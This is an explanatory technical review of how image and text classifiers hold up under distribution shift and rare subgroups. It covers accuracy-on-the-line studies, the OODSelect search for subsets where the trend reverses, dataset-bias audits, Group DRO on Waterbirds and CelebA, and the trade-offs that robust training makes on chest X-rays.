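Miller and colleagues give a simple setting in which such a line must appear. Each case has a label y of +1 or −1, and its features scatter around yμ with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Now let the environment change so that the signal μ shrinks or grows by a factor α, the noise by a factor γ, and the centre also moves by a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these into the formula gives

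Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then lie near one line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 91.9% for one classifier and from 84.1% to 75.8% for another, and their order stays the same.

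The argument requires the direction of the change to be independent of the models. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction, the last term can be large and the linear relationship can fail. It can also fail if the shape of the noise changes, or if a model's pretraining data contain information about the new environment.

How well the line fits varies by dataset. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution scores that the line accounts for.

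| Change | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The wildlife cameras have the loosest fits of the four, and pretrained models follow a different line from the other models. Miller and colleagues suggest that the pretraining photographs came from more varied viewpoints, which helps with cameras at unfamiliar angles. The tumour slides had no usable line, as models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one.

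Where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy do fall on a line, the model with the best average in-distribution accuracy is also the best out-of-distribution, so a developer can rank the candidates without data from the new environment. Miller and colleagues state this conclusion conditionally and say that more research is needed on when it applies. They also ask researchers to show that a new training method puts models above the line, because a method that raises both scores may only have moved a model along it.

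### More varied models

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) replied in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the line partly reflects which models researchers choose to plot. They tested this on the tumour slides. They took ten networks that had started from different random values and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes over the data and from ten random starts, which gave 1,000 models. They then produced 24,000 more with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalises copies that respond to the same features.

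Among models built on the same network, out-of-distribution accuracy often rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell. Further training raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the decline disappeared. The points formed a vertical strip, with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different out-of-distribution accuracy. A researcher who fixes the length of training, or keeps only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy, would miss the decline.

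The pattern was faint in some of the ten networks, and the ordinary models covered only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy. But Teney and colleagues also found falling trends in four of five other datasets, including one where the model sorts scientific abstracts by field and the test abstracts come from a different period. They do not estimate how common such cases are, but they argue that nobody can tell in advance whether a task will have one, and they advise developers to track several scores. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed theoretically that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

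### A search for photographs where the trend reverses

Even a tight line describes only the average over an out-of-distribution test set, so a model can be better on average and worse on a large part of the set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a tool for finding such parts.

They begin with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each out-of-distribution image. Each entry is 1 if the model is right on that image and 0 if it is wrong. Here is an invented example with three models and six images.

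| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Images 1–6 | Accuracy on all six | Accuracy on images 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Y | 80 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Z | 90 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 67 | 0 |

Over all six images, the models keep the order they had in-distribution. On images 1 and 2 the order reverses. OODSelect looks for the set of images, of a given size S, on which the correlation between the two accuracies is as low as possible. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so each image j gets a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

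correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

The second term keeps the total weight near S, and λ sets how strongly it does so. The correlation is Pearson's, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the points are to a straight line. The accuracies are on the probit scale, as in the study by Miller and colleagues.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. They used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose among versions of it. The correlations they report come from the remaining 20%, which played no part in choosing the images.

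One of the datasets is Terra Incognita, an older collection of camera-trap photographs of ten kinds of animal. The models were trained on photographs from three camera locations and tested on 6,122 from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all the test photographs but −0.77 over the 1,000 that OODSelect chose, about 16% of the total.

In the chest X-ray test, the models learned from four collections to tell X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without, and were tested on 71,433 images from another hospital. The correlation was 0.86 across all the test images and −0.60 on a chosen set of 55,000 (77%). The detailed results give a milder −0.46 for a set of that size.

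The search had little success with PACS, where models learn to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons and are then tested on sketches. The correlation was 0.81 over all 3,929 sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 as a clear reversal, and the largest set of sketches that reached it had 250 images. They say that a set this small may not be informative.

The next table shows the largest set that reached −0.3 in each dataset. The last column gives Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

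| Test images | Total | Correlation on all | Largest reversed set | Correlation on it | Rank correlation on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
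| Wildlife, one location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

### Would such a search always find something?

A program that searches thousands of images using the models' answers seems certain to find a bad set. Even if every entry in the table were a coin flip, some columns would by chance have more 1s for the weak models than for the strong ones, and the program would select those columns. Its choice of images also depends on the models, and in the theory of Miller and colleagues, the line breaks under that condition.

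The results on separate models address part of this objection. If the search had picked columns that looked reversed only by luck in one group of models, the chosen set should behave like a random set when new models are tested on it. Random sets of 1,000 wildlife photographs gave a correlation of 0.89, the same as the full set, and random sets of 55,000 X-rays gave 0.84. The chosen sets still gave negative correlations for new models, so the reversal is not just an accident of the models used in the search. The same search on a comparable number of PACS images found almost nothing, which also counts against the objection.

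However, the new models are closely related to the old ones, because a random split puts one size of a network family in the search and another in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the X-ray analysis, keeping each family entirely on one side of the split, and the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

The study used different models in the search and in the test, but the same images. It therefore shows that these particular photographs reverse the order of models, but not how many of next year's photographs from the same location would do so. To find out, a tester would need a rule for recognising such photographs in advance, which is hard to find. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the chosen wildlife photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest look more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in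 daylight. That would mean the model that is better on average is worse on night photographs. When they asked AI models to describe the differences for several datasets, the answers for the wildlife photographs included frost, motion blur and glare, but they judged the method inconsistent.

The program may also be selecting images only because they are difficult or mislabelled. As a control, Salaudeen and colleagues took the images that the most models got wrong. The 1,000 hardest wildlife photographs gave a correlation of −0.24, far weaker than −0.77. In very small sets of hard images, every model gets every image wrong, so accuracy does not vary and the correlation is zero. Difficulty alone therefore does not produce the pattern. Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a photograph of a coyote is labelled "dog", a good model that answers "coyote" is marked wrong and a weak model that answers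 "dog" is marked right, which produces a reversal even though the good model did not fail.

The check for extreme models gave mixed results. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions hold under rank correlation, which is true for X-rays and online comments. But at the second tumour-slide hospital, the rank correlation on the reversed set is positive, at 0.28. On the set of 1,000 wildlife photographs it is −0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, so the true value could be zero, although on the set of 1,500 it is −0.54. The evidence for a large reversed set is strong for the X-rays and comments, moderate for the wildlife photographs and weak for the sketches.

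The size of a reversed set is also easy to misread. Suppose that, in a group of 100 photographs, a stronger model is 30 points less likely than a weaker one to get 20 of them right, equally likely on 55, and 60 points more likely on 25. Its average lead over all 100 is

(−20 × 30 + 55 × 0 + 25 × 60) / 100 = 9 points

Leaving out the 25 photographs where the stronger model does best turns its lead into a deficit of 600/75 = 8 points, even though it is worse on only 20 of the remaining 75. A set of 55,000 X-rays can likewise contain many images on which the models hardly differ.

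This affects how to interpret a summary by Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports her telling MIT News that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That holds at most for the average over the chosen images, and a negative correlation does not by itself put the best model last. The correlation also does not show how large the loss is. With a correlation of −0.98, the best models could trail the worst by one point or by thirty, so a hospital choosing between two models would also need their accuracies on those images.

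Models with no training on the specific task behaved differently. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures, without further training, the correlation on the chosen sets was positive, for example 0.84 on the wildlife photographs and 0.94 on the X-rays. This fits the idea that models learn the harmful pattern from the training cameras or hospitals. But Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading the result as robustness. The images may all be equally unfamiliar to a vision-language model, or they may all be equally familiar, since many of these datasets are public and may be part of its training data.

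In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim that the positive trend "can be an artifact" of pooling different kinds of images, and the controls support that limited claim. Their chosen sets are public, so a developer can add them to an ordinary test without repeating the search, which took about 290 GPU hours for the wildlife data. A score on one of these sets should not be used to estimate performance in the field, because the search program chose the images to make good models look bad.

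### Skin photographs and the cameras that took them

OODSelect needs no information about where an image came from, but it lists images without explaining why it chose them. A hospital that keeps records of its devices can instead look for risky patterns before it trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called G-AUDIT. For every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the size of the image, it estimates utility and detectability. Utility is how strongly the attribute is associated with the correct answer, and detectability is how well a program can infer the attribute from the image alone. A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if both are high.

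Drenkow and colleagues applied it to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin lesion photographs, where the task is to separate malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
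| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size and year rank above every attribute of the patient. Image size can reveal the type of camera or the clinic, though it does not affect whether a lesion is malignant. If one clinic mostly photographs suspicious lesions with one camera, a model can score well by recognising the camera, and its score will drop at a clinic that uses the same camera for everyone. Drenkow and colleagues had already cropped and resized all the images to one format, but a program could still recover their original height and width.

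To estimate how much damage such a shortcut could do, they added an artificial attribute that a model could detect easily and varied how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis. At the strength they measured for image size and year, the worst-case loss in the area under the ROC curve was about 0.2, for example from 0.9 to 0.7. This approximate upper limit assumes that the model relies fully on the shortcut, and a real model may rely on it less.

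The audit covers only attributes that someone recorded, and it leaves out images with missing entries. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour does not help to predict the diagnosis in this collection, so a model gains nothing by using it as a shortcut. A model could still be less accurate on dark skin, for instance because it had few examples, and only a separate score for that group would reveal this.

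## Bird photographs and online comments: training for the worst group

The link between camera and diagnosis in the skin photographs is weak and unintended. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they controlled the link between the type of bird and the background and made it strong. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans or lakes) or land backgrounds (forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

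The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so errors on it can lower average training accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A model that classified images by background alone would score 95% on the training set and zero on both groups where the bird and background don't match.

In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four groups' accuracies by their shares of the training data. The average therefore estimates accuracy on images where, as in training, 95% of backgrounds match the bird.

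### How a standard model comes to rely on the background

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs, until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group, a weakness that could not be seen from its training accuracy.

Kumar (2026) suggests in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that such a model classifies most images by a shared rule and memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on the exceptions fragile. To test this, Kumar blurred each training image enough to remove fine detail but not colour or coarse shape, and recorded whether the trained model changed its answer.

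| Group | Training images | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |

A blurred lake still looks like a lake, so a model can use the background to answer. The result is consistent with memorisation, but also with a model that uses the bird's details when they conflict with the background, because blurring removes those details too.

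A simplified model shows why ERM uses the background at all. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, treat each image as two noisy signals, one from the bird with strength m₁ and one from the background with strength m₂. A linear classifier adds the two, giving the background a weight of τ relative to the bird. If it has no bias towards either answer, its accuracy is

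Φ((m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)) when the background matches the bird

Φ((m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)) when it conflicts

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. The next table applies the formula with both strengths set to 2 and 95% of backgrounds matching.

| Weight on the background (τ) | Matching | Conflicting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.55 | 97.3 | 71.1 | 96.0 |
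| 1 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 95.3 |

Average accuracy peaks near τ = 0.55. As long as the mixture stays the same, the background helps identify the bird, and a classifier that ignores it loses almost four points of average accuracy. If the mixture changes, relying on the background leads to mistakes.

### Group DRO step by step

Group DRO looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

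minimise, over all models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Finding the worst group exactly would require going through all the data before every small update to the model. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat four steps.

1. Pick a group at random, with the same chance for each, and draw a training example from it.
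2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × ℓ), where η sets the speed of the change, then divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Adjust the model to reduce ℓ, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose the four weights start at 0.25 and η is 0.5 (an invented, rather large value). The first draw is a waterbird on land, with a loss of 2. Its group's weight becomes 0.25 × e¹ = 0.68, which is 0.475 after the division, and the other weights fall to 0.175. The next draw is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1, which raises that group's weight only to 0.182. The first image therefore counts 2.6 times as much as the second in training, before counting the difference in their losses. Step 1 also favours the small group, because it draws the groups equally often, so each waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as each landbird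 on land.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of the method, which switched to whichever group was currently worst, was unstable in some settings. They prove that their gradual version brings the worst-group loss closer to its best possible value, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

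### Why the method needed strong regularisation

The group weights depend only on the losses. Once a large network fits every training image, the losses are close to zero in all groups, so exp(η × ℓ) is close to 1 and the group weights barely change. A model with zero average loss also has zero worst-group loss, so ERM and Group DRO have the same solution. On the CelebA photographs, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group under the usual settings.

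The remedy was regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried penalising large parameters 10,000 times more strongly than usual, and stopping training after a single pass over the data. The table gives test scores on Waterbirds.

| Setting | ERM average | ERM worst group | Group DRO average | Group DRO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
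| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass over the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Regularisation made ERM much worse on the worst group. A network that cannot memorise its training images will get some of them wrong, and with ERM these were the rare ones. With the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

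With the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy was still 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss on the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

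### The models on the plot

For the final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. They also included upweighting, which samples all groups equally often but does not adjust the group weights during training. The third dataset is for the sentence-pair task, where "never" and similar words tend to appear in pairs labeled as contradictions.

| Data | Method | Average | Worst group | Gap |
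|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| | Upweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 | 7.1 |
| | Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 2.1 |
| CelebA | ERM | 94.9 | 47.8 | 47.1 |
| | Upweighting | 92.9 | 83.3 | 9.6 |
| | Group DRO | 92.9 | 88.9 | 4.0 |
| Sentence pairs | ERM | 82.8 | 66.4 | 16.4 |
| | Upweighting | 81.2 | 64.8 | 16.4 |
| | Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 3.7 |

Group DRO has a slightly lower mean score than ERM but a much higher worst score, which is close to its mean. On Waterbirds, all three methods are on the Pareto frontier. Group DRO is preferable to ERM there if the worst score gets a weight above about 11%, and to upweighting as well if the weight is above 32%. On CelebA, Group DRO dominates upweighting. On the sentence pairs, both other methods dominate upweighting because it overemphasised the rarest group.

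Group DRO keeps 96% of ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes, misclassifying 6.5% of birds in the training mixture compared with ERM's 3.0%.

The results for all three methods are optimistic in one respect, because Sagawa and colleagues tuned them on validation images with balanced backgrounds, which a developer with 56 examples of the rare group would not have. They expect tuning on skewed validation data to be harder and noisier. Group DRO still helped when the groups were badly chosen. The team repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant traits such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when Group DRO used gender and 37.8% for ERM.

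### Online comments

In CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of comments on online articles, the task is to judge whether a comment is toxic. Toxicity has a naturally occurring correlation with mentions of certain identities, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Koh and colleagues evaluated models on 16 groups, formed by crossing eight identities, such as Muslim or female, with the toxic and non-toxic labels.

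ERM reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group, while group DRO reached 89.9% and 70.0%. Group DRO therefore gained 14 points on the worst group and lost 2.3 on average, or about six points gained for each point lost, compared with about eight on Waterbirds. It still misjudged three in ten comments in its worst group.

This is a better result than Group DRO achieved on the tumour slides from a new hospital and the satellite images from later years. Training and test comments contain the same groups, and the method's objective covers only changes in the proportions of known groups.

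### When the small group itself changes

The objective assumes that future cases within each group resemble the training cases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests what happens when they do not. The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. For this group, the researchers trained only on men without glasses and tested only on men with glasses.

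They compared Group DRO with three other methods that use group labels. LISA blends pairs of training images. DFR retrains only the last layer of a trained network, on data with balanced groups. PDE starts from a small balanced set and adds the remaining data in stages. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Worst group, usual split | Worst group, glasses only in the test | Average, usual split | Average, glasses only in the test |
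|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| LISA | 89.3 | 60.6 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| DFR | 80.7 | 50.3 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| The paper's method | 90.4 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 91.3 |

PDE had the best worst-group score on the usual split, 91.0, and lost 34.7 points. The paper calls this a 34.7% drop, but relative to 91.0 it is 38%. No method's average moved by more than 1.4 points, because blond men make up under 1% of the data. Blond men with glasses are rarer still, and PDE's score varied by 11 points between runs, so its exact loss is uncertain. The drop for all four older methods is too large and too consistent to be chance. The comparison leaves out ERM, so it does not show how much of their advantage over ERM survived.

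The paper's own method keeps Group DRO's weights and, before each update, shifts the image's features in the direction that most increases the training loss. The maximum shift is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the group's size, so the smallest groups get the most extra protection. This cut the accuracy loss to about 18 points.

A similar change to Waterbirds hurt performance less. When the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, PDE fell from 90.3% to 84.4%, but Group DRO rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.7%. The researchers trace the rise to three species of landbird that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, Group DRO scores 94.1% on the usual split, so the change in species lowers its score by about two points.

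### Fine-tuning on misleading pictures

Current vision-language models learn from collections of pictures and text that are too large and varied for anyone to list the groups in them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes. They collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the mistakes that a misleading feature could explain, such as answering "rainy" because a person has an umbrella, even though the picture shows sunshine.

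For each remaining case, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without. The researchers kept a case only if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 kinds of misleading feature.

They then fine-tuned two small open models on the misleading pictures for most of these kinds, and tested the models on kinds left out of training and on ordinary questions.

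| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misleading pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | None | 39.2 | 73.4 |
| | Misleading | 79.1 | 56.8 |
| | Misleading and ordinary | 68.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 41.9 | 81.2 |
| | Misleading | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| | Misleading and ordinary | 64.6 | 74.5 |

The models improved on kinds of misleading feature they had never trained on, which Group DRO does not attempt. But they lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary pictures, which became the worse group for Llama. For either model, fine-tuning on misleading pictures alone improves average performance only if more than about 29% of the pictures in use are misleading. The search that produced the benchmark started from 55,911 questions and ended with 194 that the reviewers accepted, so the real share of misleading pictures is probably far lower, even allowing for cases the search missed.

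Yang and colleagues interpret the loss as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for their ordinary performance. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid obvious answers, because the obvious answer was wrong in every training picture. Both explanations fit the smaller loss with mixed training data.

Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt without fine-tuning. It told the models that the picture might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these first. Accuracy on the misleading pictures rose by 15 points for GPT-4o and Qwen and by 23 for Llama, while accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than two points in either direction. The gains on misleading pictures were smaller than those from fine-tuning, and all three models stayed below 60% on them.

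### Whether robustness has a price depends on the average

Pan and colleagues report no "explicit tradeoff" between average and worst-group accuracy, although most of the evidence so far points to one. They trained models on 343 mixtures of the four groups for each of four datasets, including versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Mixtures that gave higher average accuracy also tended to give higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups.

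However, their average weights the four groups equally, so waterbirds on land count for 25% of it instead of 1.2%. Kumar's results show the difference this makes. Kumar used the blur test to train a more robust model without group labels. Within each kind of bird, the images whose answers changed form one group and the rest form another, and a second round of training samples these groups equally often. The next table compares this model with ERM and with a model that received the true group labels. Kumar published the second and fourth rows, and the other two can be calculated from the four group scores.

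| Score | ERM | Groups from the blur test | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, training mixture | 97.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| Average, test images as they are | 85.8 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| Average, four groups equal | 82.1 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
| Worst group | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

With the groups weighted equally, the model with true labels dominates the other two, and robustness appears to involve no loss of average accuracy. With the training weights, all three models are on the frontier, and robustness lowers the average by up to 1.7 points. If the proportions within the matching and the conflicting pairs stay as they were in training, ERM has the better average as long as birds on the wrong background make up less than about 14% of the images. They made up 5% of the training data. Pan and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the losses that Sagawa and colleagues measured. Pan and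 colleagues also say that a general theoretical link between the equal-weight average and the worst group remains an open question.

Their results are more useful as advice on which data to collect. They started from three unbalanced mixtures of each dataset and added examples either to move towards full balance or to move in the direction their formula predicted would raise accuracy fastest. After 15 rounds, the second approach had the higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, for example 73.2% against 65.8% in one of the bird experiments.

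Kumar's method recovered 23.5 of the 28.5 points gained with true labels, although only 169 of the 462 images it flagged were from the two rare groups. Flagging a common image by mistake does little harm, because the model only sees that image more often. The evidence is limited because Kumar ran the experiment once, on one dataset and with one strength of blur. Nobody has shown that a blur finds the right images when the shortcut is a fine detail.

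### Better models without worst-group training

A stronger ordinary model can also raise the worst score, as class-specific scaling of ERM's outputs did on CelebA. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) looked for such models for tabular data about people, such as income, diabetes and credit records. They compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, trying more than 340,000 combinations of settings, and divided each dataset into four groups by two traits, usually race and sex.

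The strongest ordinary models were tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, each a series of questions about the table's columns. Ensembles trained only for average performance matched or beat the methods designed for robustness or fairness on nearly every dataset. On three of the four largest datasets, an ensemble called XGBoost was significantly better than Group DRO on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Two specialised methods beat the trees on worst-group accuracy, one on a dataset of incomes and one on a small dataset of crime rates.

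These results are compatible with those on Waterbirds. Gardner and colleagues paired Group DRO with neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on tabular data, so the comparison mixes the effects of the training objective and the model. Race and sex are also unlikely to predict the label as strongly as the backgrounds do in Waterbirds, so there may have been less of a shortcut to remove. *Change is Hard*, a study of more than 10,000 trained models, also found that robust training methods help with some kinds of subpopulation shift and not with others. It is still unclear whether worst-group training would improve the trees, because Group DRO adjusts a model through small, smooth changes to its parameters, which decision trees do not allow.

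## Chest X-rays and photo classifiers: what a better worst-group score can cost

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, and found that robust training helps with only some kinds of subpopulation shift. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one that did best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds.

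Their main results are for a developer who does not know which group any example belongs to, a situation they consider the most realistic. Seventeen of the 20 methods can run without this information. Of these, the methods that normally balance the groups balance the labels instead.

### Where the methods helped

The table gives worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Main difficulty | ERM | Best of the other 16 methods |
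|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background goes with the label | 69.1 | 89.0 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | One label is rare | 41.7 | 75.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | Some patient groups are small | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| Sentence pairs | Some word patterns are rare | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| NICO++ photographs | Some pairings of object and setting are missing from training | 35.0 | 38.0 |

Taking the best of 16 scores inflates the last column, yet the gains on the last three datasets are close to zero. The three-point gain on NICO++ is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about four points.

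To find out why, Yang and colleagues split each network into the layers that extract features from the input and the final layer that turns those features into an answer. They balanced the training data for one part at a time. Balancing it for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where a spurious correlation was the main problem and by 11.9 points where a label was rare. It made no difference where some attributes were rare, and lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points where some were missing from training. Balancing the data for the feature layers never raised it by more than 1.1 points.

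Rebalancing the final layer can correct a bias towards the common label or the usual background, because that layer sets how much evidence the model needs before it gives each answer. Learning features that the network lacks takes other changes, such as more varied pretraining, which helps at least for photographs. With ERM and the same network design, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 49.4% after pretraining on about 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. The same three pretrained networks scored 40.4%, 47.5% and 52.5% on CheXpert, so pretraining on internet photographs helped much less with X-rays.

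### What the gain on CheXpert cost

The best method on CheXpert, the last-layer method DFR, raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.1%.

The task is to tell X-rays that show some abnormality from those that show none, which Yang and colleagues treat as healthy. Hospitals mostly X-ray people who are unwell, and only about 10% of the CheXpert images are of healthy patients. A model that labeled every image abnormal would therefore be about 90% accurate, slightly better than ERM.

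The published scores are enough to work out each model's accuracy on healthy patients, h, and on ill patients, s. ERM has an average accuracy of 88.6% and a balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of h and s, of 70.0%.

0.1h + 0.9s = 0.886

(h + s)/2 = 0.700

The solution is h = 47% and s = 93%. The same calculation for DFR gives h = 80% and s = 79%. The counts below are for 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them of healthy patients.

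| Model | Healthy, called healthy | Healthy, called ill | Ill, called ill | Ill, called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47 | 53 | 839 | 61 |
| DFR | 80 | 20 | 711 | 189 |

DFR correctly labels 33 more healthy patients than ERM, but it also labels 128 more ill patients as healthy. When ERM labels a patient healthy, it is right in 47 of 108 cases (44%), while DFR is right in 80 of 269 (30%). Yang and colleagues report precisions of 42.3% and 28.6%, close to the figures calculated here.

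Precision falls because the rare label has so few true cases. If π is the share of the rare label, r the share of its cases that the model finds and f the share of other cases that it wrongly gives the label, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If 10% of cases are positive, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point adds nine wrong answers per 1,000 cases, while raising recall by one point adds one right answer.

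The groups in this test combine race, sex and diagnosis. ERM's worst group was almost certainly a group of healthy patients, since ERM classified 47% of healthy patients correctly overall. Most of that group's shortfall therefore came from the rarity of the label, and only a few points came from race or sex.

DFR was barely better than ERM at distinguishing healthy patients from ill ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 86.0% against 85.4%. Most of its gain in worst-group score therefore came from a lower threshold for predicting "healthy". Calibration error rose from 5.0% to 25.6%. For a tool that decides which X-rays a radiologist can skip, clearing an ill patient is usually the worse mistake, and DFR makes it three times as often as ERM.

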